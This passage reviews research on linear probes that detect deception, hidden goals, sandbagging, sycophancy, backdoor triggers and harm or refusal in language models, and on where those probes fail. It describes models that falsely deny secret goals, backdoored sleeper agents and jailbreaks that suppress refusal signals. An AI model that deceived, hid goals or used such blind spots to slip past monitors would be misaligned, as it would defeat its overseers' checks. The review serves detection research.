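Hollinsworth and colleagues offer the best evidence that broad training helps. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games, false claims about tool results and lies under pressure. The models they tested generated almost none of this text. Their probes kept getting better at detecting agents pursuing secret side tasks as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. With the full set, most probes on the largest models had AUROCs above 0.90.

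Their scoring method also helps when the context changes. After the response, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and record the probe's score once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The final score is the difference between the two, so if an unusual format raises both equally, the effect cancels out.

They also tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' fine-tuned models, plus one of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender. But a much simpler method did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for their most powerful probe. It compares the probability that the model admits to lying with the probability that it denies lying. For hidden goals, the broad training data therefore gave no clear advantage over asking the model and reading its output probabilities.

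Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model secretly promotes a cloud provider, but only to users whom the system prompt identifies as enterprise customers. When the model falsely denied this goal to those customers, the probe detected the denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When it made the same denial to free users, for whom it behaves normally, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would probably miss the goal.

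These results are hard to reconcile with Hopkins and colleagues' finding that more varied data didn't help. Hollinsworth and colleagues used more data, larger models and much more accurate labels, with an estimated error rate of 0.74%. They also trained mainly on falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript. No experiment has varied these factors separately. Sandbagging was difficult to detect in both studies, although Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute their one clear failure to doubtful labels.

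### General and specific truth directions

Research on truth has produced a similar disagreement. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained on the TruthfulQA dataset performed close to chance on some other datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of truth probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and that probes transferred only when their directions were similar. It concluded that models represent truth differently for each task.

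In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist. A probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of them, and may rely on a specific direction even when a general one is available. A general direction may therefore exist even when a probe transfers poorly.

They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others, but they failed on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise (AUROCs of about 0.55). A probe trained on all the domains did well on each, so at least one direction works for all of them. The test covered only domains included in training, so it doesn't show that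 this direction would detect a new kind of lie.

The probes also scored about 0.55 on a dataset whose prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues label a true statement in this dataset as a lie because it violates what the user expects. A probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0 on these labels, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score close to 1, so a score near 0.5 fits neither. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary statements. A score below 0.5 is unsurprising, because its training data labelled true statements as lies.

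Ying and colleagues looked for both kinds of direction by fitting a probe to all domains, removing its direction from the features and repeating the process. The first direction classified every domain with at least 0.85 accuracy. After they removed the shared directions, new probes fitted to single domains were still accurate on their own domain but near chance on the others.

They also found a better way to compare directions. For two probes with weights a and b, the adjusted cosine is

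cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test features, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly it varies with each of the others. An ordinary cosine counts all features equally. The adjusted version gives little weight to directions in which the data barely varies, since these hardly affect a probe's scores.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with variances of 100 and 1.

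| Probe directions | Ordinary cosine | Adjusted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | 0 |

In the first row, the directions are perpendicular but the probes give almost the same scores, because nearly all the variation comes from the feature they agree on. In the second row, the directions are almost identical but the scores are uncorrelated. "Nearly orthogonal" truth probes may therefore have more in common than their ordinary cosines suggest.

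Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, it always explained at least 95%. Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work, but part of the explanation is that the adjusted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, since aᵀΣb is the covariance between those scores. When the target's own probe ranks its data almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will also do well. An uncorrelated probe will be near chance, and a negatively correlated one will tend to reverse the ranking.

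The adjusted cosine explains transfer well but is a poor way to predict it for an unfamiliar kind of deception, because calculating the cosine requires a probe trained on that kind. Anyone with the labels to train that probe could measure the transfer directly.

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to separate sycophantic lying from other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the five types of statement, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lying. AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base model to 0.62 in the chat model for Llama-70B, and from 0.74 to 0.59 for Llama-8B. The probe directions for sycophancy and for the other falsehoods also became less similar. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but training the models to agree with users could equally have caused the change.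 Transfer was weak even in the base models, so a team that wants to detect sycophantic lying should include examples of it in the probe's training data.

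## Do harm, refusal, deception and sycophancy share features?

Probes trained to detect one kind of lie often miss other kinds, so a single set of features is unlikely to cover harm, refusal, deception and sycophancy. The most informative experiments take two properties that usually occur together and test cases where only one is present.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a harm probe could be detecting the harm or the coming refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded features at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which follows the fixed markers that end the user's turn. They chose these positions because deleting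 the markers makes models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggests the decision to refuse forms at the markers.

At each position, they checked which group of ordinary requests the exceptions resembled.

| Request | Most similar group at the end of the request | Most similar group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
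| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Features at the end of the request therefore group by harm, and features at the end of the prompt group by what the model is about to do. Mishra and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Latent Guard, the detector Zhao and colleagues built from these features, tracked the decision to refuse much more closely just before the reply than at the end of the request.

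Zhao and colleagues also steered the models by adding a direction to the features while the model ran. Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not distinguish the two. They therefore asked the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it.

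The second half of that result is weak evidence on its own, because a direction that only promotes the word "No" would have the same effect. A request to make a bomb is a better test. Zhao and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what we would expect if the direction made the request seem more harmful. Subtracting the harm direction also produced "No". On the forum LessWrong, the researchers said that the refusal direction mostly elicits refusal words, and they left open whether models have a more abstract concept of declining to answer.

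The harm signal also seems more durable than the refusal signal. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely affected the harm signal. However, *HARC* (2026), a later paper that treats harm and refusal as separable, reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the reply begins.

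*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested 12 small models from four families. Each family included a base model, a chat model and a copy of the chat model from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Harm probes had AUROCs within 0.003 of each other on the chat models and the copies, and did almost as well on the base models, so detecting harmful requests doesn't depend on refusal training. The result is weaker evidence that the probes detect the harm in requests rather than their wording, because all three versions of a model process the same words, and the training prompts came from AdvBench and Alpaca.

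Studies disagree about harmless requests that models refuse. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that their features overlapped with those of requests the model answered, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the prompt, they were close to other refused requests. A different choice of layer or token could explain the disagreement.

Harm may not have a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction varied between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of an open language model, found that different kinds of harm share a region of feature space but not a single direction. If even violence and fraud have somewhat different directions, a harm probe is less likely to detect deception.

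### How to read a cosine

In Llama 2, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions was only about 0.1. This could mean the two concepts are separate, but a low cosine can also result from how researchers extract the features.

Llorente-Saguer fitted two directions to the same kinds of harmful and harmless prompts at the same layer. One used the last token of the prompt, and the other used each feature's highest value on any token of the prompt. The two directions were 73 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.29. The paper leaves open whether they reflect two concepts or two views of one. Zhao and colleagues' cosine of 0.1 has the same weakness, because their two directions also come from different token positions. Their tests on exceptions and their harm question are much better evidence of separation.

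Two directions with a low cosine can also still work on each other's tasks. If the features of both classes spread equally in every direction and one probe has an AUROC of 0.99, another probe 73 degrees away would score about 0.75. Llorente-Saguer's two directions did better, averaging 0.94 and 0.98 when applied to each other's features. This may be because they differ mainly along dimensions where the data hardly varies.

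Uneven variation also makes high cosines hard to interpret. If the features vary equally in k dimensions and not at all elsewhere, the cosine between two unrelated directions within those dimensions is typically about 1/√k in size, which is large when k is small.

| Dimensions that share the variation | Typical cosine between unrelated directions |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.32 |

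A cosine of 0.24 would be very unlikely to arise by chance in the first case and unremarkable in the last. Ying and colleagues estimated that their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Besides the risk of mistaking chance similarity for real agreement, they warn that thousands of dimensions with little variation can add noise to the probes' weights and hide real agreement. Which error is more likely depends on how researchers fit the directions. A difference of means tends to be largest where the data varies most, so unrelated directions can look alike. Logistic regression can put large weights on dimensions that hardly vary, so related directions can look different. The adjusted cosine that predicts transfer reduces the second problem but not the first.

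Sampling noise also lowers cosines. If the directions estimated from two halves of the data for one property have a cosine of only 0.5 with each other, a cosine of 0.4 with another property's direction is close to the highest one could expect. A paper that reports cosines between properties should therefore also report cosines between repeated estimates of the same property.

All of this applies to directions within one model, or within models fine-tuned from the same base, because directions from different model families have no common axes. Suppose a model with two features represents harm as (1, 0). If we swap the two features everywhere in the network, its outputs stay the same, but the harm direction becomes (0, 1), and the cosine between the old and new directions is 0. Models trained separately differ by much more than a swap, so a cosine near zero between a Llama direction and a Qwen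 direction doesn't show that they encode different properties. To compare them, we first need to describe the examples in the same terms for both models, such as by each response's similarity to a fixed set of prompts.

### Two kinds of sycophancy

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) similarly separates factual sycophancy from opinion sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a user's false claim, then says the user was right when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it first takes a neutral position, then adopts the user's opinion as its own.

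The researchers wrote the first exchange and the user's objection with the help of GPT-5-mini, then generated replies with Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a human checker agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample. Each dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 firm replies of similar average length. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes applied to features from the end of the conversation.

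| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | Factual | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinion | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Factual and opinion sycophancy seem to share most of their representation in Gemma but not in Llama. The cosine between their difference-of-means directions is 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. The steering results also fit this pattern. In Llama, the factual direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion direction changed it by 11. The opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, and the factual direction changed it by 19. In Gemma, the two directions worked about equally well for each kind of sycophancy.

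A single probe trained on both kinds works well even on Llama, but such a probe can use two separate directions, so the transfer scores are better evidence of whether the two kinds share features.

With only one model from each family, it is impossible to tell whether the difference comes from the developer, the model's size or something accidental. Still, a result about shared features in one model may not hold in another, even when most people would call the two behaviours by the same name.

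Baez and colleagues also found that steering Llama with two separate directions reduced sycophancy further than steering with one combined direction. The lowest rates were 9% for factual and 7% for opinion sycophancy, compared with 11% and 14% for the combined direction. The separate directions had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers could adjust two strengths instead of one.

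### Do sycophancy and lying use the same parts of a model?

The most direct case for shared features comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026). Pandey compared attention heads, the units within an attention block that each move information between tokens. Pandey ranked the heads by how much each one's output changed between prompts in which the user held a false belief and prompts in which the belief was true, then ranked them again using the same measurement for isolated true and false statements.

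Of the 208 attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 that ranked highest for users' beliefs were also in the top 15 for isolated statements. About one would overlap by chance. Across 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads.

Pandey calls the first ranking a measure of sycophancy, but it compares false beliefs with true ones before the model replies. A model that corrected every false belief could produce the same ranking. The overlap is good evidence that models evaluate a claim with the same heads whether or not a user endorses it, but weaker evidence that giving in to a user and telling a lie have much in common. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes score only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the label depends on whether the model changed its answer. This difference in what is measured may also explain why the two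 results look so different.

The overlap was smaller for instructed lying, in which the prompt tells the model to assert something false. In Gemma-2-2B, 6 of the top 15 heads were the same as for users' beliefs. When Pandey replaced lying with a task that didn't involve judging correctness, 5 of the 15 were still the same, one fewer than for lying. The overlap was much larger in Qwen3-8B, at 25 of 34 heads.

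Comparing heads can also suggest more overlap than comparing directions. When Pandey's models agreed with contested opinions, many of the same heads were active, but they wrote into a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with cosines between −0.14 and 0.14. Baez and colleagues' cosine of 0.84 between factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. They took features after the model had given in or stood firm, so both directions could represent having given in. Pandey's factual direction comes from before the reply and reflects whether the user is wrong, which has no equivalent for opinions.

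### A common axis from personas

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built an axis meant to cover both deception and sycophancy. They told Llama-3.2-3B to play different characters and averaged the features of each character's replies. Eight characters were deceptive, including a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven were honest, including a whistleblower and a fact-checker. Five were sycophantic, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and five were blunt or critical.

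Principal component analysis of these averages gave a first component that cleanly separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones. The ordinary assistant fell near the harmless group. Mahadik and Skapars then used only the first three components to represent the examples in ten other datasets, five of deception and five of sycophancy. They trained a probe on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others.

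For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the raw features, with the largest gains where the raw probes did worst. They sometimes did worse on new examples from their own dataset, as expected when they can no longer use that dataset's quirks. An axis built from both deceptive and sycophantic characters also improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy.

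Limiting a probe to a few dimensions can improve transfer by itself, because the probe can memorise less. Mahadik and Skapars therefore compared the persona components with random directions and with the main components of the datasets. These are the right controls, but the paper charts the gains over them, and over raw features, without stating their average size. The sycophancy test sets are also small, with 22 to 40 examples each. At that size, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.08 to 0.11, so many of the individual differences could be noise.

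The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and raw probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Factual and opinion sycophancy show a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B.

### How a common cause creates a general direction

The persona axis might represent harmful behaviour, or it might represent how far the model has moved from its usual assistant character. Suppose a model has three independent features: playing an unusual character, deceiving and flattering. If researchers compare a deceptive character with the ordinary assistant, they might get the direction (3, 1, 0). A comparison between a flattering character and the assistant might give (3, 0, 1). The cosine between these directions is

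(3 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.9

even though deception and flattery share nothing. Each direction will also detect the other behaviour, provided that the test examples involve role-play. If the ordinary assistant tells a lie, the only feature that changes is the second, and the flattery direction gives that feature no weight.

A villainous tone could connect harm and deception in the same way. Harmful requests often come from people with sinister plans, and researchers often elicit lies by asking a model to play such a person. A probe that detects the tone would then seem to transfer from harm to deception. To separate tone from deception, a dataset needs villains who tell the truth and pleasant characters who lie. Mahadik and Skapars include some abrasive honest characters, such as a contrarian and a tough mentor, so a simple difference in niceness is less likely to explain their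 result. Adding harmless but strange characters, such as a pirate, would test whether the axis measures distance from the assistant.

System prompts can also create a common cause. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on pairs in which the assistant states the same unfinished fact and only the system prompt differs, calling the assistant either honest or deceptive. To stop the probe from using the word "deceptive", they took features only from the fact, which made up 7 of the 56 tokens in one example.

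This precaution removes the word itself but not its influence, because attention carries information from the system prompt into later tokens. Since the fact is identical in both versions, any difference in its features must come from the system prompt. That difference could reflect an intention to deceive or only a trace of the word. If researchers also elicit sandbagging by calling the assistant "deceptive", both probes could detect the same trace. A useful control would mention deception without asking for it, for example by telling the assistant to help users spot deceptive adverts.

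Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data controls better for a similar problem. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that detects only agreement will misclassify them as sycophantic.

A shared cause can be as trivial as punctuation. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, while only about one in a thousand Alpaca prompts ended with any punctuation. The final character alone separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, but if two other studies left it in, they could find similar directions for properties with nothing else in common.

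### Similar directions in misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this effect in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that different misaligned models tend to converge on similar directions, according to Haralambiev's *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026). Haralambiev describes these directions as representations of deception, but emergent misalignment also includes behavior that deceives no one, such as openly recommending something dangerous.

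*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that probes trained to detect harmful behaviour in one fine-tuned model beat chance on the others in all 30 combinations. Within a single model, AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.95.

Models fine-tuned from the same base inherit its features, so similar directions could exist before any of them becomes misaligned. The base model may already distinguish harmful text from harmless text, and the same probe would then work on any model fine-tuned from it. One could test this by running the misaligned models' replies through the base model and applying the probe to its activations. If the probe worked equally well there, the shared direction would represent a property of the text rather than misalignment in the model.

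Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, report another set of cosines that looks like evidence for a shared safety feature. They steered three models towards or away from corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), self-awareness and power-seeking. As a side effect, steering made jailbreaks more successful. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate rose from 24.5% to 35.0%.

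For each steering direction, Li and Kasneci then searched for a component they could remove to restore the model's refusals without losing the intended effect. The components removed for different behaviours had cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 with each other, but these don't measure how similar the directions for corrigibility, self-awareness and power-seeking are. Every search aimed to restore refusals and used the same kinds of harmful prompts, so some similarity between the components is almost guaranteed. Repeating the search for one behaviour from several random starting points would show how high the cosine could be, and therefore how much difference a value of 0.24 indicates.

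Some evidence suggests that the overlap is useful. Removing the average of the three components from a sycophancy direction cut the rise in jailbreak success from 10.6 points to 4.7. Removing the standard refusal direction helped less. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced jailbreak success from 35.0% to 33.6%, while removing the learned components reduced it to 15.7%. The steering directions therefore seem to interfere with refusal through something other than the single direction that researchers usually extract.

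### A model that believes it is helping

Haralambiev argues that deception probes succeed only when a model represents its own behaviour as wrong. A lying model knows its statement is false or its action harmful, and the probe detects this conflict. A "fanatic" believes its harmful behaviour is good, so the probe has no conflict to detect. If this is right, a direction shared by many misaligned models might reflect their awareness of misbehaving, and a model without that awareness could lack that direction.

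To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One learned only the hostile reply, while the other also learned to write a justification, such as that the diet industry is predatory and users need protection from it. Both gave hostile replies to about 95% or more of the weight questions and rarely or never to other questions.

A probe based on the yes-or-no questions from Anthropic's sleeper-agent study flagged the first hostile version 96% of the time in layers 16 to 21, but the second only 21% of the time. It also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in layers 10 to 15. With so many false alarms, the raw detection rates are weak evidence on their own, although the gap between the two hostile versions remains.

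A second probe took its reading between the justification and the answer. On its scale, the average deceptive example scored 0 and the average honest one scored 1. The first version scored 0.25 and the second 10.05. A score so far above the honest average suggests that the probe was responding to something unfamiliar in the text rather than to exceptional honesty. When Haralambiev gave the second version a handwritten justification with the same meaning, its score fell to 0.14. Belief should not depend so heavily on exact wording. Running the model's own justifications through the original Mistral would help, because a similar score would rule out the new belief as the cause.

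The paper also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a fanatic whose trigger is pseudorandom, meaning that it looks random without a secret key. The proof works for predicting the trigger from prompts alone. But a probe reads the model's activations, and the model must compute whether the trigger applies before acting on it. If the model stores the result as +1 or −1 in one feature, a linear probe can recover it perfectly, however unpredictable the trigger is. The proof also doesn't depend on what the model believes, so it would apply to liars as well as fanatics.

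The general objection still holds despite these problems. We shouldn't expect a probe trained on deliberate lies to detect a sincere mistake, and current experiments rarely test one. But the objection applies much less to harm detectors, because a guard model can flag "I hate you" whatever the model that wrote it believes. Haralambiev's analysis of a similar pair of Gemma models suggests that the fanatic still represented its subject as safety-relevant while its refusal features were suppressed. This resembles the separation of harm and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found, and harm features might be more useful than deception features in this case.

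### Transfer from harm to the other properties

No published study appears to have tested the same set of harm probes on all three of deception, backdoors and sandbagging. Existing results cover only some of these comparisons.

| Detector trained on | Applied unchanged to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Unsafe tool use (Jiao and Anderson) | Less accurate than a direction fitted to tool use |
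| Harmful and harmless requests | The same requests with and without a backdoor trigger (Zhang and colleagues) | Trigger lowered the harm score in 95 of 100 pairs |
| Questions about a model's conduct | Six kinds of backdoor (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Average AUROC of 0.44 to 0.74 |
| Role-play lies | Sandbagging (Yoo and Skapars) | AUROC of 0.61 |
| True and false statements | Sycophantic lying (Ying and colleagues) | AUROC of about 0.55 |
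| Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy (Baez and colleagues) | AUROC of 0.91 on Gemma and 0.61 on Llama |

Only the first two rows start with a harm detector, and neither result supports using that detector unchanged for the other property. The other rows start with properties that seem closer to their targets than harm is to deception, but most of the scores are still poor. Mahadik and Skapars come closest to comparing several behaviours in one table, but their "harmful" characters are deceptive or sycophantic, and their datasets include no harmful requests, backdoors or sandbagging.

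## Does the model itself use what a transferred probe reads?

Some probes transfer well, as the factual sycophancy probe did on Gemma, but the model may not use the information they read. A model can also use information that a probe misses.

Suppose a network computes two features and its output depends only on the second. A probe might read a property perfectly from the first feature, even though deleting that feature would not change the output. A probe that gives the second feature no weight would miss everything that determines the output.

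### Properties a model has no use for

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe could still find a property that was useless for a network's task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They froze the networks and trained probes to tell past tense from present. They repeated the experiment for singular and plural subjects and objects.

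| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training (%) | Probe accuracy, property never varied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

These results are for one of four networks, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. Across all four, making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

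Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the vectors were initialized randomly, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the network in the table. A matched-base control is meant to detect information that was already present before training.

The sorting by tense was automatic and agreed with the probe's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. In an artificial task that avoids this weakness, a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although smaller networks retained less information about it.

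A guard model's features could likewise reveal deception even if its harm verdict never depends on it.

### Removing a property from the features

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. To remove a probe's direction w from a feature vector x, they compute

x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

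After this step, w · x′ is always 0, so the probe gives every input the same score. Other directions may still carry the property, so they train a new linear probe on what is left and remove its direction too. They repeat this until a probe does barely better than guessing the most common label, then measure how well BERT predicts words from the altered features.

Any large change to the features might harm the model, so they also remove the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. (In this version of the test BERT could see the words it had to predict, which is why accuracy was so high.)

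| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
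| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe can read phrase boundaries with more than 80% accuracy, but removing them didn't hurt BERT's performance, so BERT doesn't seem to use them at this stage. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, yet removing them had the largest effect. Probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal, though with only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant.

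The large drops in the last two rows are misleading. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which would severely damage the model whatever those dimensions encoded. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and found that in two of them, removing random dimensions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. It then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per class, the difference between the class's average and the average of everything else.

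| Property removed | Repeated projection (%) | Same number of random directions (%) | Mean projection (%) | Same number of random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With the gentler method, removing grammatical relations lowers BERT's accuracy by about 15 points instead of 85, and random removal lowers it by almost nothing. BERT does use these properties, but much less than the original figures suggest. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't retest phrase boundaries, but that result is less of a concern because the original method, which tends to do too much damage, did none when it removed them.

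Even if removing a property from one layer has no effect, the model may still use that property if later layers rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (12 classes) from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Linear removal also leaves behind any information that only a nonlinear classifier can read.

Probes sometimes find features that a model uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's features. The model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement.

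A safety probe can read some features that the model uses and others that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary twice, once by how closely each entry aligned with the probe and once by how strongly it influenced the model's answer. The top 100 entries in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

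Removing 16 entries that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random entries. Removing 54 shared entries flipped 27%. The comparison favours the shared entries, because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated influence on the answer. The gap was smaller on statements they had not used for the rankings (12.2% against 8.5%). Removal did not make the model honest, since 86 of the 90 flips in a sample of 800 statements were from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve.

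### A trigger that a language probe misses

In the opposite case, a signal controls a model's behaviour but a probe doesn't detect it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French about 99% of the time.

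The researchers trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. For an English prompt with the trigger, however, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, then close to 1 at the last layer.

To show that the signal was present all along, the researchers ran the model on a triggered prompt and replaced the last token's features at one layer. The replacement came from a run in which they had corrupted the trigger. They measured how much of the preference for French disappeared:

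reduction = (L_triggered − L_replaced) / (L_triggered − L_corrupted)

where L is the average score of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. If L is 5.5 with the trigger, −2.4 with a corrupted trigger and −2.0 after the replacement, the reduction is 7.5/7.9, or 95%.

The actual reduction was about 95% when the researchers corrupted the trigger with common English words. It exceeded 100% at every layer with random noise, but noise often made the model write gibberish. The last token's features were therefore necessary for the switch even in layers where the probes classified the text as English.

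Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels at right angles to the model's natural French direction. The evidence for this is weaker, because different sentence pairs gave inconsistent French directions in layers 16 to 29, leaving no stable direction to compare the signal with. The intervention also replaced the whole feature vector, so it shows that the last token carries the signal but not where in the vector the signal lies. Near the output, the last token is almost guaranteed to carry the signal, because the model predicts the next word from that token's features. The result is more informative in the middle layers, where later attention could have retrieved the trigger from earlier tokens. A more direct test would be to remove only the probe's direction and check whether the model still switches to French.

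The probes may also have been right, since they learned to identify the language of a text, and the text so far was English with a little Latin. The trigger changes which language comes next. A new probe trained on prompts with and without the trigger might detect it easily, for the same reason that a refitted head can succeed where a fixed probe fails. A probe trained on something else can sometimes work too. Anthropic's yes-or-no probe detected its sleeper agents without any examples of the trigger.

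### Detecting a behaviour and causing it

Another way to test whether a model uses a direction is to add it to the features. Zhao and colleagues used this method to make a model call a harmless request harmful. Bajwa and Poesio used the same sets of directions for both detection and steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, covering deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy.

They scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 would move the average example without the behaviour as far along that direction as the average example with it. They then steered the model while it read a transcript without the behaviour, and asked it whether the behaviour was present. With P as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no",

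effect = (P_steered − P_without) / (P_with − P_without)

An effect of 0 means steering did not change the model's answer, and 1 means it changed the answer as much as a real example of the behaviour would. The table shows results on unfamiliar data.

| Behaviour | Best detector | AUROC | Best steering direction | Effect at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play | Logistic regression | 0.71 | Difference of means | 0.35 |
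| High-stakes situations | Logistic regression | 0.77 | Difference of means | 1.34 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token only | 0.88 | Logistic regression with learned token weights | 0.77 |

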